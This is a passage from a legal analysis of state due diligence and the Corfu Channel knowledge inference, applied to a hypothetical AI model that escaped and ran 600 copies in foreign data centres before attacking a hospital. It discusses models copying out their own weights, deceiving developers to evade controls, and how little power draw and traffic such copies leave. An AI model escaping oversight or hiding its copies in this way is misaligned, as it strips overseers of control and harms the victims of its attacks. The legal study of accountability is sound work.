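The experts had valued the loss of the *Saumarez* at £716,780, but the Court could not award more than Britain had claimed. Albania owed the full amount claimed, even though the Court had not found that it laid any of the mines. In March 1950, a British minister told Parliament that the government would discuss payment with Albania soon (Hansard, 1950). The two countries settled in 1992 for two million dollars.

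### How the inference fared in later cases

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the United States wanted the Court to draw the inference. It had justified its use of force partly by claiming that Nicaragua was arming rebels in El Salvador. The Court accepted that weapons had passed through Nicaragua until early 1981, but refused to infer that the government was responsible for the shipments. It quoted the passage from *Corfu Channel* about control of territory proving nothing by itself.

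The judges also noted that El Salvador, Honduras and the United States had been trying to stop the same traffic. If all three had failed, even with the far greater resources of the United States, the continued flow of weapons could not show that Nicaragua was allowing it. The main difference from *Corfu Channel* is that the Court there had specific evidence that Albania was watching the strait and could have seen the minelayers.

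The United States also failed to prove its claim in *Oil Platforms* (2003), where the attacks it blamed on Iran included a missile strike near Kuwait on the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged tanker. The United States said the missile came from the Fao peninsula, Iraqi territory that Iran had captured. It relied on aerial and satellite pictures, and on a Kuwaiti officer who said he had seen missiles launched from there. The Court found the pictures too unclear, and the officer had not said that he saw the launch of this missile. Iran's control of the peninsula could not help the United States unless the United States first proved that the missile came from there.

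The inference was even less useful for the mine that damaged the *Samuel B. Roberts*, because the ship struck it in international waters, which no state controls exclusively. In both incidents the United States also wanted the Court to infer who had carried out the attack. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court had refused to draw that sort of inference from circumstantial evidence.

The Bosnian genocide case raised the question of whether a state's exclusive control of documents should allow the same liberal use of inference as exclusive control of territory. Judge Al-Khasawneh, dissenting over Serbia's redacted minutes, drew on *Corfu Channel* and thought it should. The majority would not shift the burden of proof to Serbia and instead cited *Corfu Channel* for the rule that exceptionally grave charges require certainty.

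The facts also fitted the Corfu Channel precedent badly. The killings at Srebrenica took place in Bosnia, not in Serbia, and the UN tribunal had already documented them. The Court did infer that leaders in Belgrade must have been aware of a serious risk of genocide, which helped establish that Serbia had failed to prevent it. But the Court based this inference on the leaders' close ties to the Bosnian Serb forces and on what they had heard about the danger, not on control of the place where the killings happened.

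In *Ukraine v. Russia* (2024), the Court rejected Ukraine's claim that killings, disappearances and torture in Crimea amounted to racial discrimination by Russia. Russia had controlled Crimea since 2014 and Ukrainian investigators could not work there, so Ukraine argued that it was entitled to rely more freely on inference. The Court was not persuaded that the victims had suffered because they were Crimean Tatars or ethnic Ukrainians. Political opposition to Russian rule was another possible reason, and the Court held that a person's political position is not part of their ethnic origin. Ukraine's lack of access could explain why its evidence was indirect, but could not rule out political opposition as the reason.

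Ukraine did better where it needed less inference. Figures showed a steep fall in the number of pupils taught in Ukrainian, and the Court found that Russia's handling of schools had breached the treaty against racial discrimination. Ukraine also won a claim under the treaty on terrorist financing, because Russia had failed to properly investigate suspected offences that Ukraine had told it about. Ukraine's own diplomatic notes proved that it had told Russia, and a state can keep such records without access to the other state's territory.

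### Conditions for the inference

None of these later cases turned on an inference of knowledge from territorial control. The Court has never set out a formal test for when it will draw one, but the five cases together suggest the following conditions:

1. **The claimant has proved where the harmful activity took place, and the accused state had exclusive control there.** Britain proved this about the minefield. The United States could not prove where the missile came from, and the mine in *Oil Platforms* was in international waters.
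2. **That control is the reason direct evidence is missing.** This was true of Albania's coast and of Crimea, but much less so of Srebrenica.
3. **There is separate evidence that the state was watching, or was otherwise well informed.** Albania's own notes and gunfire supplied it. In *Nicaragua*, the failure of better-equipped states to stop the weapons pointed the other way.
4. **Somebody keeping that watch would have noticed the activity.** The experts' tests were meant to show this, and the dissenters' best arguments are that they did not quite succeed.
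5. **Several facts support the same conclusion, and no other reasonable explanation remains.** Ukraine's main claim about violence in Crimea failed here.
6. **The claimant asks the court to infer knowledge, not who did the act or why.** Britain failed to prove collusion and still won.
7. **The state knew early enough to do something about it.** Albania had about two hours, on the assumption most favourable to it.

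## What a state can be taken to know about AI running on its territory

Albania lost the Corfu Channel case because it kept a close watch on the strait and, in the Court's view, could not have missed the minelaying. State D would like a court to infer in the same way that State B knew about the AI system. State B's data centres ran 600 copies of the model, State D's police had no right to search those centres, and someone in State B supplied the machines and electricity.

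### Why a data centre is like a coastline

A model always runs on chips in a particular building, and one state has exclusive control over the land under it. That state decides whether to grant planning permission and can send in inspectors or police. So once State D has traced the copies to servers in State B, it has proof that the harmful activity took place on territory the accused state controlled, which the United States lacked in *Oil Platforms*.

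State D also has a good reason for lacking direct evidence. Its police may not investigate on another state's territory without permission, and the judgment against the British minesweep shows that the Court would not approve if they did so anyway.

The argument is strongest for training. Training a leading model uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months and can use as much electricity as a city, so a government with a working energy regulator will know that the site exists and who owns it. But it may not know what the chips are computing. Even if a runaway system were training its own successor there, State D would need further evidence that officials had reason to ask what the site was being used for.

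### Why it is also unlike one

The copies in State B are only being run, which takes far less power than training. If each of the 600 copies needs one eight-chip server drawing about 10 kilowatts, together they would draw 6 megawatts. That is 2% of the supply of a 300-megawatt site, and the copies are probably spread over several sites. Electricity meter readings also don't distinguish a server running an escaped model from one running a bank's chatbot.

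The copies' arrival would be just as easy to miss. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes, and large data centres handle transfers of that size all day.

The biggest difference is that Albania's look-outs worked for the state, while the people in a data centre work for a company. The Court could therefore treat what the look-outs must have seen as something the government knew. Data centre staff may notice odd traffic or a stolen credit card, but the government doesn't know about it until somebody tells an official. The staff also usually can't see what a customer is computing, and the customer may be in another country and never have met them. In its 2020 statement, which CCDCOE reproduces, Israel made the related argument that a state typically controls or oversees a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised.

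State D has to prove what officials in State B knew, and the evidence of that is in State B's files. A government in State B's position would probably also argue that State D doesn't need an inference because the hospital has its own logs, but those logs show only where the attack came from.

For ordinary commercial servers, then, the inference mostly fails for lack of monitoring. State D needs evidence that State B was monitoring its networks and that the monitoring would have detected these copies. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, collects facts that might support such a finding. Some are technical, such as a jump in bandwidth, unusual password activity or malicious software with a well-known signature, and only a government that monitors networks would see them. His other examples concern the state itself and look more useful to State D: whether it routinely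 runs monitoring that should detect such an operation, whether its police had already taken some step in the case, and whether the operation used government machines.

A court could test the second half of this claim by having experts rent servers in State B, run a harmless model that produces the same pattern of traffic, and see whether State B's existing monitoring raises an alert. The Court's experts ran a similar test when they sent a boat past the monastery at night. Krylov objected that the observers in that test knew a ship was coming. This matters less here, because automated monitoring works the same way whether or not a test has been announced.

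The case for presuming knowledge is strongest for government machines. Coco and de Souza Dias mention a proposal by the legal scholar Wolf Heintschel von Heinegg that a court should presume a state knew of an unlawful operation if it started from non-commercial infrastructure under the government's exclusive control. The government could rebut the presumption. Kreuzer rejects any presumption that rests only on where an operation came from, and the *Corfu Channel* judgment supports him. Still, a ministry can search its own servers and produce its own logs, so it seems fair to expect it to explain activity on them, though one would not expect the same explanation about a private company's customers.

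### Knowing about an escape, or only about the risk

"State B knew" could mean several things, and they need different evidence.

**Knowledge of the particular escape** means that officials knew this model had escaped, or that copies of it were running on servers in their country. ORF, an Indian think tank, lists victims' reports and a state's own intelligence as typical sources of actual knowledge. This is the hardest kind of knowledge for State D to prove, but proving it leaves little dispute about what the officials knew.

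**Knowledge of a general risk** means that officials knew models of this class could escape and break into other people's systems. After the incidents of 2026, few governments could deny knowing this, but it is unclear how far such knowledge helps to prove a breach. Coco and de Souza Dias argue that the duty begins when a state knows, or should know, of a serious risk of an unlawful operation, however remote, and that it depends on how much the state knows, not on how soon the operation will happen. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes the narrower view that the duty covers only operations that are under way or imminent, so general worries about AI would not trigger it.

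The Bosnian genocide case lies between these views. It was enough that Serbia was aware of a serious risk of genocide, even without certainty that it would follow, but that risk came from particular forces in a particular place. The knowledge that advanced models sometimes escape is much vaguer. It seems specific enough to support a claim that State A should have supervised its AI companies, but far too general to support a claim that State B should have searched its data centres that week.

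**Constructive knowledge** is what a state ought to have known, whether or not it did, and it can concern either the escape or the risk. A well-known version of the test comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher fixated on a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. Despite months of warning signs, the family lost because they could not point to a moment when the police should have recognised that risk, and State D could easily lose for the same reason.

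### What governments have accepted

Most governments that recognise a binding duty accept constructive knowledge. The national positions collected by CCDCOE show that Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland accept it in some form, as does the African Union's common position. The exception is New Zealand, which is sceptical that the duty exists and says that, if it does, only actual knowledge should count.

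This agreement helps State D less than the list suggests, because no one on it proposes to infer knowledge from a server's location. Austria and the African Union repeat the Court's warning that control of territory does not prove knowledge. The African Union would decide case by case, in light of the information, technical ability and money available to the state. Sweden accepts constructive knowledge only "in principle" and adds that the difficulty of discovering such activity affects what a state should have known. Ireland says that states lack a shared understanding of when constructive knowledge is enough.

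Norway offers the most practical test, which is whether a state would have become aware of the operation "in the normal course of events". Norway considers this more likely if the operation used publicly known, easily detected malware than if it used something sophisticated and new. The test would therefore work against State D if an escaped model wrote its own tools, but might not if the model used old tools from the internet.

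The *Tallinn Manual* also accepts constructive knowledge, which depends on what a reasonable state would have discovered in the circumstances. It acknowledges that advances in malware could make this very hard to prove. It does not require states to monitor their networks, but if a state does monitor them, that bears on whether it knew.

The United Nations experts' 2021 formula, "is aware of or is notified in good faith", is narrower because it leaves out what a state ought to have known. Kreuzer nonetheless reads the passage as recognising that states may have to seek information, because the experts also expected them to "detect" and "investigate". That reading seems strained, since the experts expected those steps from a state that already knew of a problem.

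The standard is widely accepted but rarely defined. Oyarzábal, who asked the International Law Commission in July 2026 to analyse it more closely, tied it to the vigilance a good government shows in identifying risks. He also doubted whether a strictly territorial idea of due diligence suits problems like those of cyberspace. If the Commission agrees with him on both points, claimants may rely less on where a server stood and more on what a competent government would have looked for.

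### A warning as proof of knowledge

Notifying the state avoids most of these difficulties. A state that has received a credible warning can't claim it didn't know the information in it, and the sender has a dated copy.

Giving notice also helps against governments that reject the rest of the law. In a 2021 statement reproduced by CCDCOE, the United States said that it had not identified the state practice needed to support a general duty of due diligence, but that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". Canada treats the matter as an expectation, not yet a binding rule. It would not expect much of a state that failed to detect harmful activity because its technical means were limited, but it would expect a response once that state was aware. Austria gives an example close to State C's situation. A state traces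 an attack on its foreign ministry to another country and notifies that country, which rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. Austria considers the refusal a breach of the duty.

A warning proves more about what a state knew if it is specific. A message saying only "There is malicious traffic from your country" proves very little, but one that lists network addresses with times, describes the model and includes a sample of its commands proves that the recipient knew where to look. The UN experts said that a notified state should acknowledge receipt, and that doing so doesn't mean it agrees with the contents. State D should ask for that acknowledgement, because a state that gives one can no longer claim that it didn't receive the message.

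A state's knowledge may also depend on who has read the warning. OpenAI's email to Services Australia waited a day and a half in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. It would be odd if a government could postpone its knowledge by leaving its mail unread, but harsh to treat it as knowing the contents of every message sent to any of its offices. The obvious compromise is to count a warning from the moment it reaches the contact point the state has named for receiving them. A warning from another government deserves more weight than one from a stranger, and Japan's example of when the duty would arise involves a "credible notification from another State".

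### Laws that tell governments about AI incidents

A government may also know about an escape because its own law made a company report it. Kreuzer points out that every state, rich or poor, can pass such a law, and cites the European Union's two network security directives as examples. The newer one, NIS 2, covers cloud and data centre companies. There are now also rules specifically for AI, and what a government would learn from them varies a good deal. The table gives California's SB 53 as enacted in September 2025.

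| Rule | What it covers | Who learns of it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
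| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | The same duty, with deadlines | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious security breaches, including a model copying out its own weights; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm |
| NIS 2 | Significant incidents at essential and important companies | The national response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
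| US testing before release | Advanced models whose developers agree to it | The federal government | Up to a month before release |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits at six companies | The companies and their auditors | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

SB 53 would leave many escapes unreported. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the threshold for that is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, well above State D's loss of 100 million dollars. If no patient was hurt, a law like California's would require a report only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

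If a report does arrive, it goes to California's emergency office, not to the federal government. That probably doesn't matter in international law. Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the organs of a territorial unit are organs of the state, so the United States could not easily disclaim responsibility for California's inaction. Whether one office's knowledge counts as the whole country's is less settled, but the Court in *Corfu Channel* was willing to infer a government's knowledge from what its coastguards would have noticed.

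The European rules raise the opposite problem. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the EU can't be a party to a case before the International Court of Justice. A report to the AI Office therefore doesn't by itself show that the Dutch or Irish government knew anything, and State D would have to find out whether anyone passed it on.

Both sets of AI rules also apply to developers and give a host state very little information. NIS 2 covers data centres, but it requires a company to report trouble that affects its own services or causes considerable damage to others. If a rented server works normally and the customer pays the bill, the owner has nothing to report until it learns what the customer is doing. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with malicious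 cyber activity. Even that proposal would not have covered copies that were merely running, because it concerned training.

A government can also learn from testing what a model can do before anything goes wrong. According to the consultancy EY, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, announced agreements in May 2026 for early access to several developers' models. Newsday (2026) reports that an executive order in June set up a voluntary framework for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced systems before release. If testers found that a model could break out of its environment, and the same model later did, State D would have evidence of knowledge much more specific than a general worry about AI.

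The framework itself is hard to obtain. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says the administration reportedly finished it in August and declined to publish it. In a letter of 9 September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and others urged the president to release it. A foreign government would have even less chance of seeing individual test results. Public acts are easier to use as evidence, because a government that restricts a model for what it can do has put on record that it knows of the risk. The Center for American Progress also notes that in June the administration applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models.

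The White House accord of September 2026 adds the least evidence of what the government knew. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the approach self-regulatory. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. An auditor normally reports to the company that hired it, so an audit is evidence of what the company knew, and of what the government knew only if someone sent it a copy.

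### The state that never asks

The perverse result is that a government that tests models, collects incident reports and monitors its networks creates evidence against itself, while one that does none of these things can truthfully say it didn't know. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that having to prove knowledge leaves a gap when cyberattacks are hard to trace. That gap would be widest for governments that do the least to find out what is happening on their territory.

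Constructive knowledge is meant to stop a state from escaping responsibility through ignorance, but some versions don't. Kreuzer says that in practice a state has to use the channels of information it already has. Taken alone, that would excuse a state with no channels, so he adds that a state must at least set up the basic laws and institutions that put it in a position to learn of harmful activity. Coco and de Souza Dias go a little further. They deny that states must actively look for harmful operations, but they think a state must have the minimum capacity to learn of them, and that this is probably a duty to achieve a result, not just to try. Having no cyber response team would then be a breach in itself, whatever the state knew. The minimum depends on the state's means.

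Human rights law offers a precedent for blaming a state that failed to look for a danger. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), mudslides had killed people in a town where they were a known danger, and the European Court of Human Rights faulted the authorities for failures that included not setting up observation posts. Because the authorities knew of the general danger, they had a duty to find out more specifically what was happening. That reasoning fits State A fairly well, because it knows which few companies build the most advanced models and can require them to report, but it fits State B less well, because a search for rogue copies could start in any data centre.

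Judge Alvarez went much further in his separate opinion in *Corfu Channel*. He would have treated every state as knowing, or having a duty to know, about harmful acts committed anywhere it had local authorities. The majority did not adopt this rule. It would cover practically every data centre, and to comply, governments would have to inspect what people compute and send, which some would welcome a pretext to do. Kreuzer argues that a duty to monitor all digital activity would itself violate human rights law.

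A duty to make companies report serious incidents avoids most of that danger, because it doesn't involve reading anyone's traffic. Kreuzer still classes reporting laws as good practice and not yet an obligation, because too few states have adopted them out of a sense of legal duty. State D could therefore cite the lack of such a law as evidence of carelessness, but probably couldn't win on that alone.

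Governments may also have less incentive to stay ignorant than it seems, because they want to know about dangerous models for their own security. The United States sought early access in 2026 without pressure from any court, then kept the framework secret. State D is probably more likely to face a government that knows a good deal and discloses none of it than one that never asked.

### States A, B and C

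A court could readily find that State A, where the company built the model, knew of the general risk, especially if State A tests advanced models or has restricted any. If its testers examined this model and recorded that it could escape, State A knew of something close to the particular danger. A court could not infer that State A knew of the escape merely because the company did. If the company noticed the escape six days before the attack, it could have stayed silent until then without breaking a 15-day reporting deadline. Under the European code's five-day deadline for a model that copies out its own weights, the report would have been due the day before the attack. If State A had such a rule but produces no report, either the company broke the rule or State A is withholding the report, and a court could reasonably ask which.

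**State B hosted 600 copies and had no warning.** The number of copies matters only if each had some chance of coming to an official's attention. If that chance was one in a thousand for each copy, and the copies were independent, there was about a 45% chance that at least one did. That is far below the certainty the Court demanded in *Corfu Channel*, and an official who received one complaint about one server would not have known about the other 599. A court could still ask State B to explain what its response team had received and whether it had seen any public alert about the model. If State B had received and seen nothing, and State D has no evidence of monitoring that should have caught the copies, the claim that State B knew before the attack fails. The result would be different for any damage the copies did after State D told State B where they were.

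**State C**, which hosted 300 copies and had received a warning, had actual knowledge of whatever the warning contained from the time it reached the right office. If the warning listed 40 addresses, State C knew of 40 servers, and a court could also treat it as knowing of any others that a prompt check of those 40 would have revealed. State D doesn't have to show that State C knew a hospital was the target if the warning made clear that an escaped model was running there and attacking other systems. State D would have difficulty proving knowledge if the warning mentioned only "suspicious activity". State C had 48 hours to act on what it knew, compared with nearly two hours for Albania.

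## Proving that the state did too little

State C was warned, had 48 hours to act and did nothing. If State D can prove that, a court will have little trouble deciding what State C should have done. The case against State A is harder to prove. State A may have had an AI law, inspectors and a company that filed every report on time, and the model still escaped. State D then has to show that a reasonable government would have done more.

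The Articles on State Responsibility are little help in proving that a state did too little. The International Law Commission writes in *Breach of an International Obligation*, its commentary introducing the rules on breach, that evidence and proof "fall entirely outside the scope of the articles". The Articles also contain no standard of care. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, proposes that due diligence could become a general rule alongside them. Until courts adopt a rule like that, State D has to take the standard from whichever duty it relies on.

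### Why the harm does not prove the breach

Due diligence is a duty of effort, so a careful government can have an accident without breaking it.

Suppose ten states have leading AI companies. Nine supervise them properly, and each has a 1% chance of a serious escape in a given year. The tenth is careless and has a 5% chance. Over many years, about 36% of escapes will come from the careless state (5 ÷ 14). An escape is therefore evidence of carelessness, because it raises the chance that the state it came from is the careless one from 10% to 36%. That is still too low to meet any standard of proof.

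A court has to look at the effort itself. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, lists what the required effort depends on: the state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, the likelihood and severity of the harm, and the vulnerability of potential victims. State D can point to the last two because its victim was a hospital. The other states differ a good deal in capacity and control. State A could have regulated the company before the escape, while State C could only have shut down servers afterwards.

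The Tehran embassy case shows how a claimant can prove capacity. The Court found that Iran's authorities knew from the embassy's calls for help that they had to act urgently. It also found that they had the means to act and completely failed to do so. It contrasted this failure with the government's response to an attack on the same embassy nine months earlier, when it sent Revolutionary Guards who quickly freed the ambassador and his staff. State D could look for a similar response in State C's past, such as a fraud case in which its police seized servers within hours.

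Courts may also leave governments some room for error. In the Bosnian genocide case, as Forlati notes in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, the Court held that a state is responsible only for manifest breaches of the duty to prevent genocide. If judges applied the same standard to AI, State D would probably lose on any question about which sensible regulators could disagree, such as how many inspectors to hire, and would do better if it could point to an indisputable failure.

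### A road without an assessment

The International Court of Justice found such a failure in its *Judgment of 16 December 2015*, which decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. In one, Nicaragua complained about Route 1856, a road nearly 160 km long that Costa Rica was building beside the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. Nicaragua made a procedural claim that Costa Rica had not assessed the road's environmental impact beforehand, and a substantive claim that soil washing off the road had significantly harmed the river.

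The Court unanimously upheld the procedural claim. Before a state starts an activity that could damage a neighbour's environment, it must find out whether there is a risk of significant cross-border harm. If there is, it must carry out a full environmental impact assessment before work begins. Costa Rica's lawyers said it had made a preliminary assessment when it decided to build the road, but they produced no evidence of one. The Court then assessed the risk itself, largely from the road's length and location. The road followed the river for 108 km, about half of that within 100 metres of the bank, and it passed through one protected wetland and close to another.

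Costa Rica also pleaded an emergency, because Nicaraguan troops had occupied a disputed area on the border. But it had declared the emergency after the work began, and the road would take years to finish. Its environmental studies of 2012, 2013 and 2015 did not help its defence either, because they examined the effects of stretches it had already built.

The substantive claim failed despite extensive expert evidence. Nicaragua's main expert estimated that the road added 190,000 to 250,000 tonnes of sediment to the river each year, while Costa Rica's figure was about 75,000. The river already carried roughly 13 million tonnes, so even the highest estimate was at most 2% of that. Nicaragua had not directly measured the total sediment load of its own river. The only measurements before the Court, from 2011 and 2012, showed no significant effect from the road. Nicaragua also had not identified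 which fish species the road had allegedly harmed.

To prove significant harm, Nicaragua needed to know the river's condition before the road was built, how much the road had changed it, and whether the change mattered. It could prove the procedural breach with little more than the route, the date work began and the absence of a document. Costa Rica had to produce that document, according to Dugard (2015), in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*.

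*Pulp Mills* had ended similarly. Argentina failed to prove pollution, but the Court held by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and notify before it authorised the mills.

The drawback is that a procedural win alone would not get State D its 100 million dollars. The Court declared that Costa Rica had broken the law and treated that declaration as a sufficient remedy. It refused compensation because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm.

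### Judging the risk as it looked at the time

Once people know that an accident happened, they tend to think it was easy to foresee. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter in case of a flood. Of those asked to decide before any flood, 24% thought the precaution worthwhile, while 57% of those who knew that a flood had occurred found the city negligent for not taking it. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference, so judges probably can't avoid the problem just by reminding themselves of it.

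A court can also limit the evidence it considers. It can first fix a date, as the Court did when it assessed the risk from the road as of the end of 2010. For State A, the obvious date is the day the company began the test from which the model escaped. The court can then give its experts only documents that existed on that date, and ask them how likely an escape looked and what precautions they would have advised. Ideally, the experts would not know how the test ended, though that would be hard to arrange after a famous incident.

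American federal courts do not let a claimant use improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, but may admit them to prove that a precaution was feasible. The International Court of Justice has no such rule, but the distinction is sensible and would apply to OpenAI's decision after the Australian breach to cut its research environments off from the live internet.

Establishing the date matters even more because the standard of diligence can rise quickly. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that measures diligent enough at one time may become insufficient as knowledge advances. A government that let companies test agents with live internet access in January 2026 has a better excuse than one that still allowed it in October, after the summer's incidents.

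Hindsight can also favour the accused state. In the other joined case, Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had dredged the river without a proper assessment. The Court found that Nicaragua had not needed an assessment because the dredging programme had never posed a risk of significant harm. It relied partly on reports and testimony from experts the parties called for the case. Dugard, whom Costa Rica had appointed, called this approach backward-looking. He warned that it lets a state use the lack of proven harm to argue that it had no duty to take care when it planned the project.

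That criticism seems right in principle, although Nicaragua did at least have a 2006 study that found no significant effect on the flow of Costa Rica's Colorado River. If State D failed to prove that the model from State A's company did the damage, State A could try the same argument, saying that nobody had needed to assess the company's tests because they had turned out to be harmless.

### The evidence and who holds it

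State D can collect a good deal of evidence without State A's help, but most of it concerns rules and warnings. State A holds most of the records of what officials did.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | What powers officials had, and which risks no rule covered | Public |
| Enforcement records | Whether officials used those powers | Fines and court cases are mostly public; the state holds inspection files and dropped investigations |
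| Ignored warnings | What the state learned, and when | The sender has the message; the state has any record of its response |
| Practice of comparable states | Which precautions were feasible and usual | Laws are public; day-to-day practice often isn't |
| Technical standards | What specialists recommended at the time | Public, sometimes for a fee |
| The company's safety reports | What the developer had found out about its model | Summaries are often public; the company holds the full results, and so does the state if it received them |

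A gap in the law can be strong evidence when the state also ignored a warning. In 1862 a private shipyard near Liverpool was building a warship, later named the *Alabama*, for the Confederacy in the American Civil War. The United States' minister in London repeatedly warned the British government and sent it sworn statements. The ship left while officials were still considering the matter, and it went on to capture dozens of American merchant ships. In 1872 an arbitral tribunal held that Britain had not exercised due diligence. The tribunal found that Britain's orders to detain the ship came too late to be carried out, and that Britain could not use the limited powers its laws gave it as an excuse.

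The case closely resembles that of an escaped model, since a private company's product left the country and did harm elsewhere. But Britain and the United States had agreed by treaty, before the arbitration, which duties the tribunal should apply, whereas State D has no such agreement with State A.

State D can compare State C's police with those of the many other countries that have data centres. Comparisons are less useful against State A, because only a few countries have companies that build the most advanced models. If those countries are all lax, the comparison helps State A. State D would then have to argue that the usual practice was itself careless, and that argument would be hard to win against several powerful governments at once.

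Technical standards are most persuasive when they are specific. A published recommendation to isolate test environments would be strong evidence that a test environment should not have had internet access, especially if State A's own standards body had written it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is too general to settle that question.

The company's safety reports could help either side. If the company published a finding that the model tried to escape its test environment, and the regulator asked no questions, State D has a good argument that State A did too little. If the company reported that the risk was low, State A can reply that it reasonably relied on the people who knew the model best. The court should then ask whether anyone independent had checked the report, and whether State A had the staff to understand it.

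### What the missing assessment would be for AI

The nearest equivalent to Costa Rica's failure would be letting a company test a dangerous model before anyone had assessed whether it could escape and do harm abroad. Coco and Dias include impact assessments among the measures states may have to adopt for AI, along with testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation. If international law clearly required such an assessment, State D could prove a breach without reconstructing how the model escaped.

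International law doesn't clearly require a state to carry out an impact assessment for an AI system, and the rule is unsettled even for roads and rivers. Bhandari (2015), in *Certain Activities and Construction of a Road*, complained that international law offers almost no guidance on when a state must carry out an environmental assessment or what the assessment must contain. Donoghue (2015), in *Separate opinion of Judge Donoghue*, doubted that state practice supports a specific duty to carry one out.

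State A could also argue that it never had the duty. The Court placed the duty on the state pursuing the activity, and Costa Rica was building the road itself. A private company owned the mill in *Pulp Mills*, but Uruguay had authorised the mill. In most countries a company needs no permit to train or test a model, so State A may have neither pursued nor authorised the activity. Donoghue expressly left aside private activities that are not attributable to the state.

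The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, also from 2001, does call for prior authorisation and risk assessment. But its articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, and State A would deny that a disabled computer network qualifies.

Donoghue's opinion also suggests a way around the objection. In her view, the general duty of due diligence applies at every stage of a project, including planning, and a state that went ahead with a risky activity without assessing it "would be hard pressed to explain" that decision. State D could therefore use the missing assessment as evidence that State A breached this general duty. This claim is weaker, because State A can answer that it controlled the risk in some other way, but it still seems the sounder one to bring today because it doesn't depend on a new, separate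 duty to assess AI.

State D has a stronger case if State A's own law required an assessment. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A government would have difficulty calling a precaution unreasonable after making it compulsory, although failing to enforce such a law is not automatically a breach of international law.

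Failing to answer a warning may be another procedural breach. The UN experts expect a state to acknowledge a warning, but that expectation is part of a voluntary norm, so silence alone probably isn't unlawful. Silence also doesn't prove inaction, since State C's police might have seized the servers without writing back. State D should ask for the police records as well as any reply.

### When the breach happens

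Under Article 14(3) of the 2001 Articles, the breach of a duty to prevent an event begins when the event occurs. An earlier version, which the International Law Commission discussed in 1978, stated more plainly that the state must have failed in prevention and that the event must have followed. In the Bosnian case the Court applied this rule to genocide, but added that a state's duty to act begins earlier, when it learns or should have learned of a serious risk. State C's breach therefore dates from the attack, but the evidence for it is what the state's police did in the 48 hours before.

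A state that has only prepared to commit a wrongful act has not yet committed a breach. The International Law Commission cites a dispute over the Danube, in which Czechoslovakia built works on its own territory to divert the river. The Court held that the breach came only when Czechoslovakia diverted the water, because until then it could have abandoned the scheme. By the same reasoning, State D could not claim that State A broke a duty to prevent harm merely by letting a company build a dangerous model.

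A state breaches a duty to assess a risk beforehand when the activity goes ahead without an assessment, whether or not harm follows. The timing of the breach can decide whether a treaty applies, because the obligation must bind the state at that time. Suppose the company begins its test in February, State A joins an AI safety treaty in March, and the hospital network fails in April. If the treaty requires states to prevent harm abroad, the breach falls in April and State D can rely on it. If the treaty requires an assessment before testing, State A's failure came in February, before the treaty bound it. Even under the duty to prevent harm, a court would probably consider only what State A could still have done after it joined.

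The wording of the duty also determines which event State D must prove. Under a duty to prevent significant harm abroad, that event is the hospital's loss of its network. If a treaty instead required states to keep dangerous models contained, the event would be the escape, and State D could prove a breach without showing what the copies did afterwards.

A breach can also continue over time. In the International Law Commission's example, the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged land in the United States, and the breach lasted as long as the pollution did. If the copies in State C kept the hospital offline for a week, State C's conduct during that week would also count, and continued inaction could make the breach more serious.

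State D has suffered a loss, so Article 14(3) doesn't bar its claim. The article would matter more to a neighbour, State E, that found copies of the model in its own hospitals and removed them before they did any damage. State E could not show that anyone broke a duty to prevent harm. It might still win a declaration that State A should have assessed the risk, if a court accepted either a specific duty to assess it or Donoghue's view that a state can fail in due diligence at the planning stage.

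## Showing that prevention would have worked

To win its 100 million dollars, State D must prove both that State C ignored the warning and what would have happened if State C had acted. No log or police file records the second, because it didn't happen.

The International Court of Justice restated the test for causation in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Responsibility does not depend on causation, but a state seeking reparation has to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. Roughly, "certain" concerns the facts, and the usual test is whether the claimant would have escaped the loss but for the state's unlawful conduct. "Direct" concerns how far along a chain of consequences a state has to pay.

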